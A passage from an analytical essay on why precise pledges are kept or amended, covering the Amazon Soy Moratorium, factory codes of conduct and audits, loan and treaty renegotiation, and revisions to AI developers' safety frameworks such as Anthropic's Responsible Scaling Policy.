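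These pledges set an exact date but left most other terms vague. Neither specified how much each company had to do, and "net" meant that newly planted trees could make up for felled forest. Even if deforestation continued, an individual company could truthfully say that it had helped the effort to stop it.

The Amazon Soy Moratorium was much more specific. In 2006, the main soy traders in Brazil promised not to buy soy grown on Amazon land deforested after July of that year, a cutoff they later moved to July 2008. The companies that joined bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy.

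The traders could check where soy came from without relying on farmers' word, because industry, campaigners and government agencies set up a monitoring system that used satellites and aircraft. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch) reports that in the 2018/19 season the system covered areas with 98% of soy production, and that analysts checked every clearing larger than 25 hectares for soy. If they found soy on newly cleared land, the traders stopped buying from that farm.

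Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of the new soy area in the Amazon came from clearing forest in the two years before the agreement. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 1%, even though farmers had added 1.3 million hectares of soy. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna where the agreement didn't apply, 11% to 23% of each year's new soy area still replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013. This suggests that Brazilian soy farmers had not simply lost interest in clearing land.

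The comparison doesn't establish how much forest the agreement saved, because the government was also tightening its own controls and farmers may have cleared forest for cattle instead. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effect using triple differences, a method that compares deforestation before and after the agreement, inside and outside the area it covered, and on land that is and isn't suitable for soy.

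Suppose, for example, that inside the area the yearly rate of deforestation fell by 1.2 percentage points on land suitable for soy and by 0.4 points on other land, a difference of 0.8 points. If the rate also fell by an extra 0.2 points on soy land outside the area, where the agreement didn't apply, something else must have caused that part of the difference. The estimated effect of the agreement is the remaining 0.6 points. Government policy is much less likely to distort this result, because the new controls applied across a larger region than the agreement did, as UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon* explains.

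Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that the soy moratorium reduced deforestation by 0.66 ± 0.32 percentage points, which amounted to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest over ten years (range 9,000 to 27,000). Deforestation was 35% lower than it would have been without the agreement, according to Mongabay's *Soy moratorium averted New Jersey-size loss of Amazon rainforest* (2020). The researchers found no sign that the agreement had pushed deforestation into other regions, although later work suggests that some of it may have moved to the Cerrado. Of the three families of pledges, only this one has a serious estimate of what would have happened without the promise.

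Brazil's Forest Code is a useful comparison because it is also precise and applied to the same farms. It requires landowners in the Amazon to keep 80% of their land as forest. During the moratorium, at least 627 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso cleared forest illegally under the Code, but traders excluded only 115 for violating the moratorium. The numbers differ partly because the moratorium covered only the land where soy grew, so a farmer could illegally clear forest for cattle next to an old soy field without violating it.

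The Code was also harder to enforce. About half of the registered farms with large recent clearings had escaped a government embargo, and those under embargo could sell their crop through a neighbour. Owners could make up for some older clearings by paying for forest elsewhere, so a satellite image of a farm couldn't show whether the farm complied. The moratorium didn't allow this, and a farm that broke it lost its main customers.

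### How the moratorium ended

The moratorium was temporary at first, and the parties extended it several times for short periods. In 2016 they agreed to continue it until they judged that the forest had good enough protection from other measures. This condition was far vaguer than the rule about buying soy, but it was not why the traders eventually left.

Farmers had long complained that the moratorium was stricter than the law, which allowed them to clear up to 20% of their land. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law that took tax benefits away from companies in such agreements. In April 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the state to withdraw the benefits, as Reuters' *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'* (2025) reported. In August Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against two trade associations and 30 exporters after complaints that the agreement was an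 illegal boycott by buyers. CADE ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay 250,000 reais a day, but a federal court blocked the order within days.

On 5 January 2026 the main industry association, Abiove, announced that it was withdrawing from the Soy Moratorium, and large traders including Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi gave up the commitment, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). In August the Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalising companies for taking part were constitutional, as AP reported in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026). CADE permanently closed its case on 7 October, according to Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026). By then the traders had been out of the agreement for nine months, and Abiove was referring to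 it in the past tense.

The traders mostly kept their promise while it lasted. They have since left the moratorium, so a trader that buys soy from newly cleared land today breaks no promise under it. A compliance rate for the years before 2026 would look excellent but leave out the most important event, the traders' withdrawal.

Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, expect the withdrawal to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 0.67 million. They base this on the estimate for the first decade and assume the agreement would have continued to have a similar effect. The forecast is plausible but quite uncertain. WWF, which defended the moratorium in the Supreme Court, helped fund the work.

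### Why some exact pledges lasted longer than others

The soy traders' promise was easier to check than the egg and emissions pledges because satellite images showed newly cleared fields without relying on reports from traders or farmers. When a company misses its emissions target, the public usually finds out only if the company discloses it, and about three in ten companies with 2020 targets reported nothing.

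The moratorium's exact wording made satellite monitoring easier, since an analyst could compare a recent image of a farm with one from July 2008. Rausch and colleagues credit its "clear rules" and shared monitoring system. Gibbs and colleagues also list simple requirements among the reasons for its success, but they give several others, including the small number of buyers, the government's efforts against deforestation and the involvement of campaigners. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

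The traders had a strong reason to adopt the moratorium, since a Greenpeace campaign had threatened the industry with boycotts. Any farmer they excluded had few other buyers, which gave farmers a strong reason to comply. Egg campaigners also pressure companies by naming those that fall behind, but Radisson still deleted its deadline. The companies that missed their emissions targets faced hardly any pressure.

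The moratorium also cost soy farmers fairly little. At least 9.7 million hectares of suitable land had been open fields or pasture since before the cutoff, and the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the agreement. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between prices for farmers under the moratorium and prices in nearby areas outside it. In their view, land speculators had more to lose than soy growers. Cage-free eggs may not cost shoppers much either. In a British poll for Compassion in World Farming, 67% of people said they would pay extra for them, at an estimated 6p a week, though answering the poll did not commit them to paying.

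The Mato Grosso law made the promise expensive for the traders to keep. After almost twenty years in the agreement, they withdrew less than nine months after the Supreme Court allowed the state to take away their tax benefits. Their promise was as clearly worded as before. Its exactness may have helped the state, since the agreement's published rules and member list let officials easily identify which companies had joined.

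Laws can also push companies to keep their pledges, as American states did by banning the sale of caged eggs. Stefan Reichelstein, an accounting scholar at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that emissions targets become more credible where companies pay a significant price for carbon. Researchers could measure how much a cage-free pledge adds to a state's ban by comparing companies in that state that have and have not made the pledge.

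None of these figures isolates the effect of precise wording. The egg count includes only pledges with public deadlines, and the emissions research includes only targets for 2020, so neither has a group of vaguer pledges for comparison. The forest pledges vary in wording, but the moratorium also had better monitoring, fewer parties and a penalty for farmers, unlike the pledges of 2010 and 2014. Any of these could explain its better record.

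A fairer test would compare similar companies whose pledges are worded differently. For example, researchers could take supermarkets in the same state, watched by the same campaigners, and compare those that promised to make "all eggs" cage-free with those that set a date for both shell eggs and ingredients. They would still have to allow for selection, because companies that are more likely to keep a pledge may also be more likely to word it precisely.

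The end of the moratorium will provide another, imperfect comparison. Most of the traders that left still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation. Tiago Reis, who co-wrote the forecast, told Superinteressante in *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia* that he expects them to keep strict controls for soy bound for the European Union, about 15% of Brazil's production, and to sell the rest without such checks. Satellite images will still show whether farmers plant soy on newly cleared land. If they do, it will be hard to blame the looser wording alone, because the industry gave up its shared monitoring and its joint refusal to buy at the same time as its exact rule.

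## Supplier codes of conduct in global factories

The soy traders could keep their promise only if farmers complied, which satellites could largely reveal. Clothing and shoe brands also depend on others, because their codes of conduct set rules on pay, hours and safety for factories they neither own nor run. Compliance with these codes is harder to check, since satellites cannot show how late staff work.

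Brands write the codes, but factories have to follow most of the rules in them. A strict overtime limit is good for a brand's reputation, while the factory has to stay within the limit and still deliver on time.

### From the code to the next order

Nike wrote its first code in 1992 after critics attacked conditions at its suppliers. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause 2006), a study of more than 800 of those suppliers in 51 countries, reprints the March 2005 version. Factories may not hire anyone under 18 to make shoes or under 16 to make clothes. They may require no more than 60 hours of work a week, or the local legal limit if that is lower. But the 60-hour limit applies only "on a regularly scheduled basis", so a factory that requires 75-hour weeks before a big delivery could argue that those weeks were not regularly scheduled.

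After audits and visits, Nike's local compliance manager gives the factory a grade from A to D. The grading criteria are more exact than the code. A factory gets a C if its staff work between 60 and 72 hours a week, and a D if at least 10% of them work more than 72. It also gets a D for forced labour, pay below the legal minimum or falsified records. Nike's buying staff are supposed to consider the grade when deciding where to place orders.

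Each of these steps can fail. The code may leave the factory an excuse, the factory may hide breaches from the auditor, and the auditor may miss or ignore the rest. Even an accurate grade has no effect if the buying department ignores it. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke report in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) that compliance managers often complain that their colleagues in purchasing don't take them seriously. Suppliers complain that orders still depend on price, quality and speed.

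Exact rules from different buyers can also conflict. The World Bank estimated in 2003 that companies had more than 1,000 codes, and many factories work under several at once. Some brands specify the exact position of fire extinguishers, and suppliers told Locke and colleagues that they had to move the extinguishers depending on which brand's auditor was coming. If every brand had asked only for extinguishers within easy reach, one arrangement might have satisfied them all.

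### How Nike's suppliers performed

All of Nike's suppliers had to sign the same code, but they complied with it to very different degrees. Between 2002 and 2005, Nike put 575 factories through its most thorough audit, which covered more than 80 items. The factories scored 65% on average, with individual scores from about 20% to about 90%. The wording of the code can't explain this range, because it was the same for every factory.

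Location explained part of the variation in scores. Factories in the Americas averaged 77%, while those in Nike's South Asian region, which included India and Indonesia, averaged 58%. Scores were higher in countries with a stronger rule of law, which alone accounted for 9% of the variation. Larger factories scored lower, and foreign ownership made no clear difference.

Factories that depended more on Nike had lower compliance scores, the opposite of what we would expect if the threat of losing orders made factories comply. A factory that worked only for Nike scored about 4 to 9 points lower than a similar factory that did almost no work for it, depending on whether the comparison accounted for region. Perhaps the threat wasn't credible, because Nike would have struggled to replace a factory that worked only for it. Locke and colleagues suggest that factories with several customers faced pressure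 from all of them.

Scores were also higher at factories that Nike's staff visited more often, and this remained true when Locke and colleagues left out visits by compliance staff. The visits that seemed to matter were by production and quality specialists, who sometimes helped factories reorganise their work. But Nike may simply have sent these specialists to factories that were already better run.

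The evidence conflicts on whether conditions improved over time. Among the 117 factories that had the thorough audit at least twice, the average score rose from 64% to 70%. But of the 763 factories with more than one letter grade, only 22% improved, while 42% stayed the same and 36% got worse.

Locke and colleagues suggest that because the thorough audit relied heavily on documents, factories may have learned to prepare better paperwork and coach their workers, while the local managers who gave the letter grades were harder to fool. But Nike's staff also said that the company had become more demanding, so the falling grades may partly reflect stricter grading, much as stricter monitors can make a country's human rights record appear to worsen.

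The journal version, *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, likewise concludes that monitoring alone had limited results. Distelhorst and colleagues cite Locke's later book on the subject, published in 2013, for the finding that conditions had improved at some suppliers but stagnated or deteriorated at many others, despite years of effort by global companies.

### What auditors miss

The number of violations in an audit report depends on who did the audit as well as on the factory. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, and found that:

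- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations.
- All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more.
- Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer.
- Each extra training course that the best-trained auditor had taken added 0.14 violations, so seven more courses added about one.

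Each of these differences is modest, but they can add up. Suppose a mixed-gender team that is new to a factory and paid by the buyer records eight violations. If the effects multiply, as they do in the statistical model, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, would record about 6.6 under the same factory conditions, or 17% fewer.

The auditing company assigned people mainly by language and availability, so the differences between teams probably come from the auditors rather than the factories. Short and colleagues couldn't establish the reasons for these differences. One possible reason for the gender difference is that most workers in these industries are women, who may talk more openly to other women.

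Auditors also found fewer violations with each successive audit, and 2.8 fewer in the fourth than in the first. The factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them. Auditors found only 0.2 more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so last-minute tidying probably explains little of the decline. Falsified records could explain more, because a factory can keep them ready all year.

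An exact limit on working hours can give factories a reason to falsify their records. Suppose a factory whose staff work 66 hours a week gets a C if it shows the auditor its real records, which costs it $100,000 in lost orders. If it shows false records, it loses nothing unless the auditor notices, in which case it gets a D and loses $300,000. Falsifying is then cheaper on average if auditors catch fewer than a third of false records. If the brand doubles the penalty for a C to $200,000, falsifying is cheaper on average if auditors catch fewer than two-thirds. Harsher penalties for admitted breaches can therefore make the data less accurate without reducing working hours.

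It is hard to know how often factories falsify records, because successful falsification looks like compliance in the audit report. Auditing companies clearly expect it, since they train staff to detect manipulated payrolls.

Better auditing may still help. In a companion study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained and the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach, and also when they faced a greater risk of public exposure. The managerial and enforcement accounts of treaty breaches would each predict some of these results.

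### Fire exits, overtime and unions

A code's provisions differ in how easily an auditor can check them, even when they are equally exact.

| Provision | What an auditor can check | How a factory can hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked fire exits | The doors themselves | Unlock the doors for the visit |
| A limit on weekly hours | Time and pay records, interviews with workers | Alter the records and coach the workers |
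| Freedom to join a union | Mostly interviews, since the lack of a union may have innocent causes | Dismiss organisers and give another reason |

Much of an auditor's checklist covers things the auditor can see. The auditing company in the research by Short and colleagues used 28 yes-or-no questions on health and safety, including eight about toilets and one about blocked or locked aisles and exits.

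Union rights are much harder to reduce to such questions. Short and colleagues left freedom of association and collective bargaining out of their count of violations because auditors told them that such categories applied only to certain factories or meant different things in different countries. Nike's code also covers the subject loosely, mentioning freedom of association among its opening principles but not in the list of specific standards that follows. A factory that denies the right gets a D only where the right is legal.

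Other abuses that leave few traces also seldom appear in audit reports. According to ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’*, the consultancy BSR examined 235,000 breaches that auditors had recorded over three years in reports for Sedex, a supplier-audit scheme. Only 935, or 0.4%, were specific to gender. Factories may discriminate against women or harass them more often than auditors record, since workers may not tell a visiting auditor about it.

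Auditors can miss visible breaches too. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan was certified under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom could not escape because emergency exits were locked and windows were barred. Both clearly violated the standard. An auditor can check a fire exit in seconds, but the result is reliable only for that day and only if the auditor reports it honestly.

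Recorded violations do not reliably show which provisions factories keep, so it is more useful to look at what happened to safety and working hours when something other than the wording changed.

### Rush orders and lean production

Buyers sometimes make their own codes hard to follow. Suppose a code limits the work week to 60 hours, and a factory with 500 workers accepts an order that needs 120,000 hours of sewing in four weeks. Each worker has to work 60 hours a week. If the buyer then changes the design and delays sewing by a week but keeps the same deadline, each worker has to work 80. The factory can break the code, deliver late or try to hire extra workers, whom it may not be able to find.

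Nike has publicly acknowledged that its last-minute changes, poor forecasts and growing number of styles contributed to bad conditions. It sold 175 styles of shoe in 1980 and offered almost 1,200 in its spring 2000 collection alone. Oxfam interviewed workers, managers and buyers in a project covering 15 countries and concluded that demands for fast delivery and lower prices contributed significantly to exploitation.

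Nike tried to help its suppliers handle such demands better by teaching them lean production, a way of organising factories that it adapted from Toyota. Lean factories hold less stock between stages of production, and workers check their own output and can stop the line when they find a serious defect. Clothing factories sent managers to Sri Lanka for eight weeks of training and paid their tuition. The programme did not teach them how to comply with the code, and Nike held these factories to the same labour standards as its other suppliers.

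Distelhorst and colleagues compared how grades changed between 2009 and 2013 at factories that adopted lean production and at others in the same 11 developing countries. They estimated that lean production reduced the share of factories with a C or D for labour standards by 15 percentage points. The labour grades mainly reflected pay and working hours. Health and safety grades showed no clear improvement, and labour grades did not improve at factories in China.

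Distelhorst and colleagues think that lean production changed how managers treated workers. A worker who can run several machines and spot defects is expensive to replace, so the factory has a reason to offer better pay and hours. Better planning could also reduce overtime. But better management systems would also have helped factories store chemicals properly and keep exits clear, so if they had been the main cause, safety should have improved as well.

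The lean factories were generally larger plants that already supplied Nike, and its managers nominated many of them, so the selection was not random. Distelhorst and colleagues checked whether these factories were already improving faster before the programme and allowed for extra monitoring by Nike, and the result held. It is harder to rule out that lean factories simply kept better records. Failure to record hours accurately is enough for a D, so a factory could improve its grade by fixing its timekeeping without reducing working hours.

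### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, which housed many garment factories, collapsed and killed about 1,100 workers. Under intense public pressure, many global retailers signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural repairs at their suppliers' factories. Unlike an ordinary code, which mostly binds the factory, the Accord also bound the buyers. It combined exact duties with independent inspections and arbitration of disputes.

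No estimate isolates the effect of the Accord, let alone that of its wording. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used national labour surveys to compare garment workers with workers in other industries before and after the disaster. Their results combine the effects of safety audits, a higher minimum wage and retailers' growing reluctance to use small subcontractors.

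According to the economics website VoxEU, *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* found that working conditions, including health and safety, improved by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average worker ahead of 67% of workers. But working hours rose by an average of 1.8. A summary of an early version of the paper adds that women's wages rose at first but were 20% lower by 2016, and that fewer workers may have received written contracts. In *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, Nagashima (2024) reviews the version published in 2023 and describes the overall improvement as dramatic.

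In Bangladesh, where the Accord paid for building inspections, conditions became safer but hours got longer. In Nike's supplier factories, lean production improved grades for pay and hours but had no clear effect on safety. Ordinary codes had long contained rules on pay, hours and safety, so each programme seems to have improved mainly what it gave factories the means or a reason to change.

The longer hours may have come from the shift away from subcontractors, since the remaining factories had to do more of the work. Buyers' demands could also have contributed. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) describes a "sourcing squeeze" in Bangladesh since the disaster and reports that workers at the lower levels of clothing supply chains still face chronic rights violations.

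It is also unclear how much of the retailers' money reached the factories. In interviews described on a London School of Economics blog, managers at factories in the new safety programmes complained that they had to make costly repairs without financial help, and none had received a loan. This may be one reason the country's garment manufacturers' association appeared to oppose continuing the Accord, even though factories in the programmes reported better wages and safety.

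## Changing a commitment instead of breaking it

A company that wrote its own commitment can change it instead of breaking it. A factory that exceeds the overtime limit in a buyer's code of conduct can't change the code, so it has to cut its hours, admit the breach or hide it.

Suppose an AI developer has promised thirty days of safety testing before every release, and a rival's launch leaves it only ten. It could keep the promise by releasing the model twenty days late, or break it by releasing on time. If it had made the promise to a specific party, as a borrower does to a bank, it could ask that party for a waiver, which would excuse one failure without changing the wording. It could also withdraw the promise, or amend it to require only ten days, in which case ten days of testing would fully comply.

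### Why exact wording favours amendment

Exact wording makes a breach more expensive because outsiders are more likely to recognise it. Suppose that keeping a promise about testing would delay a release by three weeks and cost the developer $50 million in sales, while being found to have broken it would cost $100 million in contracts. If the promise is "thirty days", outsiders have a 90% chance of establishing a breach, so breaking it costs $90 million on average. If the promise is "adequate testing", the chance is 20% and the average cost is $20 million. Amending either promise would cost $30 million in bad publicity, which is less than the average cost of breaking the exact promise but more than that of breaking the vague one.

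A developer that cares only about these consequences will test for ten days under either promise. It will amend the exact promise to allow this, and quietly decide that ten days is "adequate" under the vague one.

Now suppose an outside body has to approve any amendment, which raises the cost of amending to $60 million. Complying with the exact promise is then the cheapest option, so the developer tests for thirty days. The vague promise still has no effect, because the developer can reinterpret it without amending it. In this example, exact wording secures compliance only if amending is also expensive.

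Some developers have specified who may reinterpret their promises. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a passage was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update.

### Loans and treaties

Lenders and borrowers often change precisely worded commitments. A loan agreement might require a company to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. If the company expects its debt to reach 4.2 times earnings, it can ask the bank to raise the limit to 4.5 for a year, and the bank may want a higher interest rate in return.

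Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, examined loans from financial institutions to publicly traded American companies. They found that the parties renegotiated more than 90% of long-term agreements before they were due to end. The changes to the loans' amount, length and price were large, but distress or default was rarely the cause. More often, the parties renegotiated because they had learned something new about the borrower's credit, its investment opportunities or the wider economy. In *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, Roberts later found that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or about once every nine months.

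Frequent amendment doesn't show that a promise was worthless. But a borrower needs the bank's consent to change a loan's terms, and the bank can refuse or charge a fee. A company can amend its own safety policy without anyone else's consent, unless it has given someone a veto.

Governments sometimes plan for renegotiation from the start. Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that states unsure how an agreement will work out can limit its duration and renegotiate once they know more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, partly because some countries without nuclear weapons didn't want to commit permanently to untested terms. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

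Many treaties also allow a member to leave after giving notice. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 exits from multilateral treaties since 1945, so exit is uncommon but not abnormal. He points out that governments may accept deeper obligations if a treaty has an exit clause. The clause also lets them leave lawfully instead of breaking the treaty.

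Canada used such a clause to leave the Kyoto Protocol, which required it to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at 6% below the 1990 level. In 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level, roughly a quarter more than its target allowed. In December 2011 the government gave the required year's notice. Its environment minister said that complying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for emissions credits from other countries. Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the target period ended, so the other members never ruled on whether it had missed the target.

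Canada stayed in the 1992 climate convention that led to the Protocol. Under the convention, developed countries had committed only to adopt policies "with the aim of" returning emissions to 1990 levels. Canada's emissions were far above those levels too, but it could remain a member without an obvious breach. Unlike the convention, the Protocol also had penalties for missing a target, so the difference in wording only partly explains Canada's choice.

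A dataset that covered only the Protocol's members at the end of 2012 would omit Canada, just as some counts of corporate pledges omit companies that deleted their deadlines.

### How developers revised their frameworks

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In October 2024 the company reported that its latest tests had finished three days late, and it issued a new version of the policy that extended the interval to six months. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay had allowed better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That may well be right, but missing the deadline by three days still led the company to double the interval. If the policy had required only "regular" tests, the company would have had no breach to report.

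OpenAI's framework of December 2023 barred it from releasing a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, whatever other companies did. In April 2025, a new framework allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the release had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

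Two months earlier, OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The clause was added shortly before the first trigger, ChatGPT agent in July, but OpenAI responded by adding protections.

Anthropic's change of May 2025 came even closer to the point at which the commitment would apply. The ASL-3 security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was supposed to protect a model's weights from theft, including by employees. In version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May it replaced this with a promise to deal with "basic insider risk". Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

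The new text was more exact. It defined a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has that access or can request it temporarily. "Sophisticated" therefore referred to an employee's access, not skill. The standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger from weapons-related misuse was many people getting around a model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model. This suggests the old requirement was unnecessary, but the same argument could have been made months earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about what the standard required, with some believing that even technical employees with authorised access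 shouldn't be able to steal the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had. The amendment settled the disagreement in favour of the reading that was easier to meet.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause the training or delay the release of new models whenever it could not meet the safety standard for them. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the second version widened this exception. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. The wider exception was in a footnote, while the main text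 of version 2.2 still committed Anthropic to "pause training" until it had the required security.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations involving extremely capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. It also promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do.

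Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. Tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company's warnings did little to persuade governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the security the later levels seemed to require might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

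How close Anthropic was to a trigger depends on the threshold. Karnofsky writes that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the levels that called for protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause, potentially of several years, or something equivalent.

Another threshold was much closer. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If Anthropic had failed to rule it out, the old policy's precautionary rule would have applied, as it had with Claude Opus 4. The new version replaced this threshold with a higher one, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have required only modest immediate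 changes, though. Anthropic already met the required security standard and would mainly have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. It was already publishing reports on much the same subject.

The promise that Anthropic dropped was firm but not very precise. The company had defined ASL-3 in detail and met it, but had left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined. It had therefore promised to pause unless it met standards that it had not yet written. It could have written standards that were easy to meet, but it openly amended the policy instead. The company says that easy standards would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

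ASL-3 was easier to define precisely because it was the nearer standard, and it was also easier to meet. So the fact that Anthropic kept it doesn't show that precision was the reason.

Anthropic paused some training within months of dropping the pledge, so the removal did not mean that it would never hold back training. In April 2026 it amended the policy to say more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. It had reported no pause under the pledge in the two and a half years the pledge was in force. The summer pause was much narrower than the one it had promised, which would have stopped the training of every comparable model until the required security was ready.

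### Learning, or breach with notice

Karnofsky defends the rewrite as a correction of design mistakes. He thinks a rigid commitment helps only if its writers can predict the future well enough to choose the right one. Otherwise, it can force a company to spend heavily on the wrong precautions, or encourage staff to follow only the letter of a rule they think is unreasonable. He believes a policy should be hard to change for bad reasons, but not for good ones.

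He also thinks the old policy worked in one important respect, by making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something very like it. He credits the policy with making many departments cooperate on the problem. This is an insider's judgement, with no comparison company to check it against. If he is right, though, the commitment had an effect before Anthropic weakened it, and the later amendment doesn't undo that. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

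Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite and ended with a more positive one. They compare three options Anthropic had if it couldn't meet its own standards. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception about competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they prefer. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would ever pause.

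The opposing view is that Anthropic broke its promise, even though it gave notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that announcing the change early was much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release. But people had relied on the old text when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, so he argues that the company should lose some trust even if changing course was right.

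The precision of the pledge was part of what made people rely on it. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic staff told him the policy, unlike any vague earlier promises about not advancing AI capabilities, was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

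A policy can specify exactly when a company will pause and also let the company's board change that rule. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

### Judging a particular amendment

The date of an amendment is the easiest thing to check. An amendment made just before a commitment is triggered is more suspicious than one made years ahead, because the company already has a good idea of what the old text would require it to do. A late amendment can still be honest, since companies often discover that a rule is badly written only when they try to apply it.

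| Change | Direction | Distance from the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer interval between tests | Weaker | After tests had finished three days late |
| OpenAI, April 2025: clause on competitors | Weaker, with conditions | Three months before its first "High" rating |
| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | Weaker | Eight days before the standard first applied to a release |
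| Anthropic, February 2026: general pause pledge removed | Weaker on pausing, stronger on reporting | Up to about two years for the costliest standards, perhaps weeks for a cheaper one |

The direction of a series of changes matters more than the direction of any one change. If a company amended its promises only because it had learned something, some changes should make them stricter. In Zhu's count, which was largely machine-coded, most changes weakened the promises. Anthropic has revised version 3.0 at least four times, most recently in the edition of 8 July 2026, and not every revision loosened it. The April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

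Another of these revisions shows that an exact number can still leave room for dispute. Readers had pointed out that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic replied that it meant the overall pace. That threshold is presumably harder to reach, since progress also depends on computing power, but Anthropic clarified its meaning publicly, at a time when no model was in dispute.

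Approval is the weak point in all of these cases. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, which is a real check on the company's managers. But the policy doesn't give the Trust or any regulator the power to veto an amendment, whereas a bank can refuse to change the terms of a loan.

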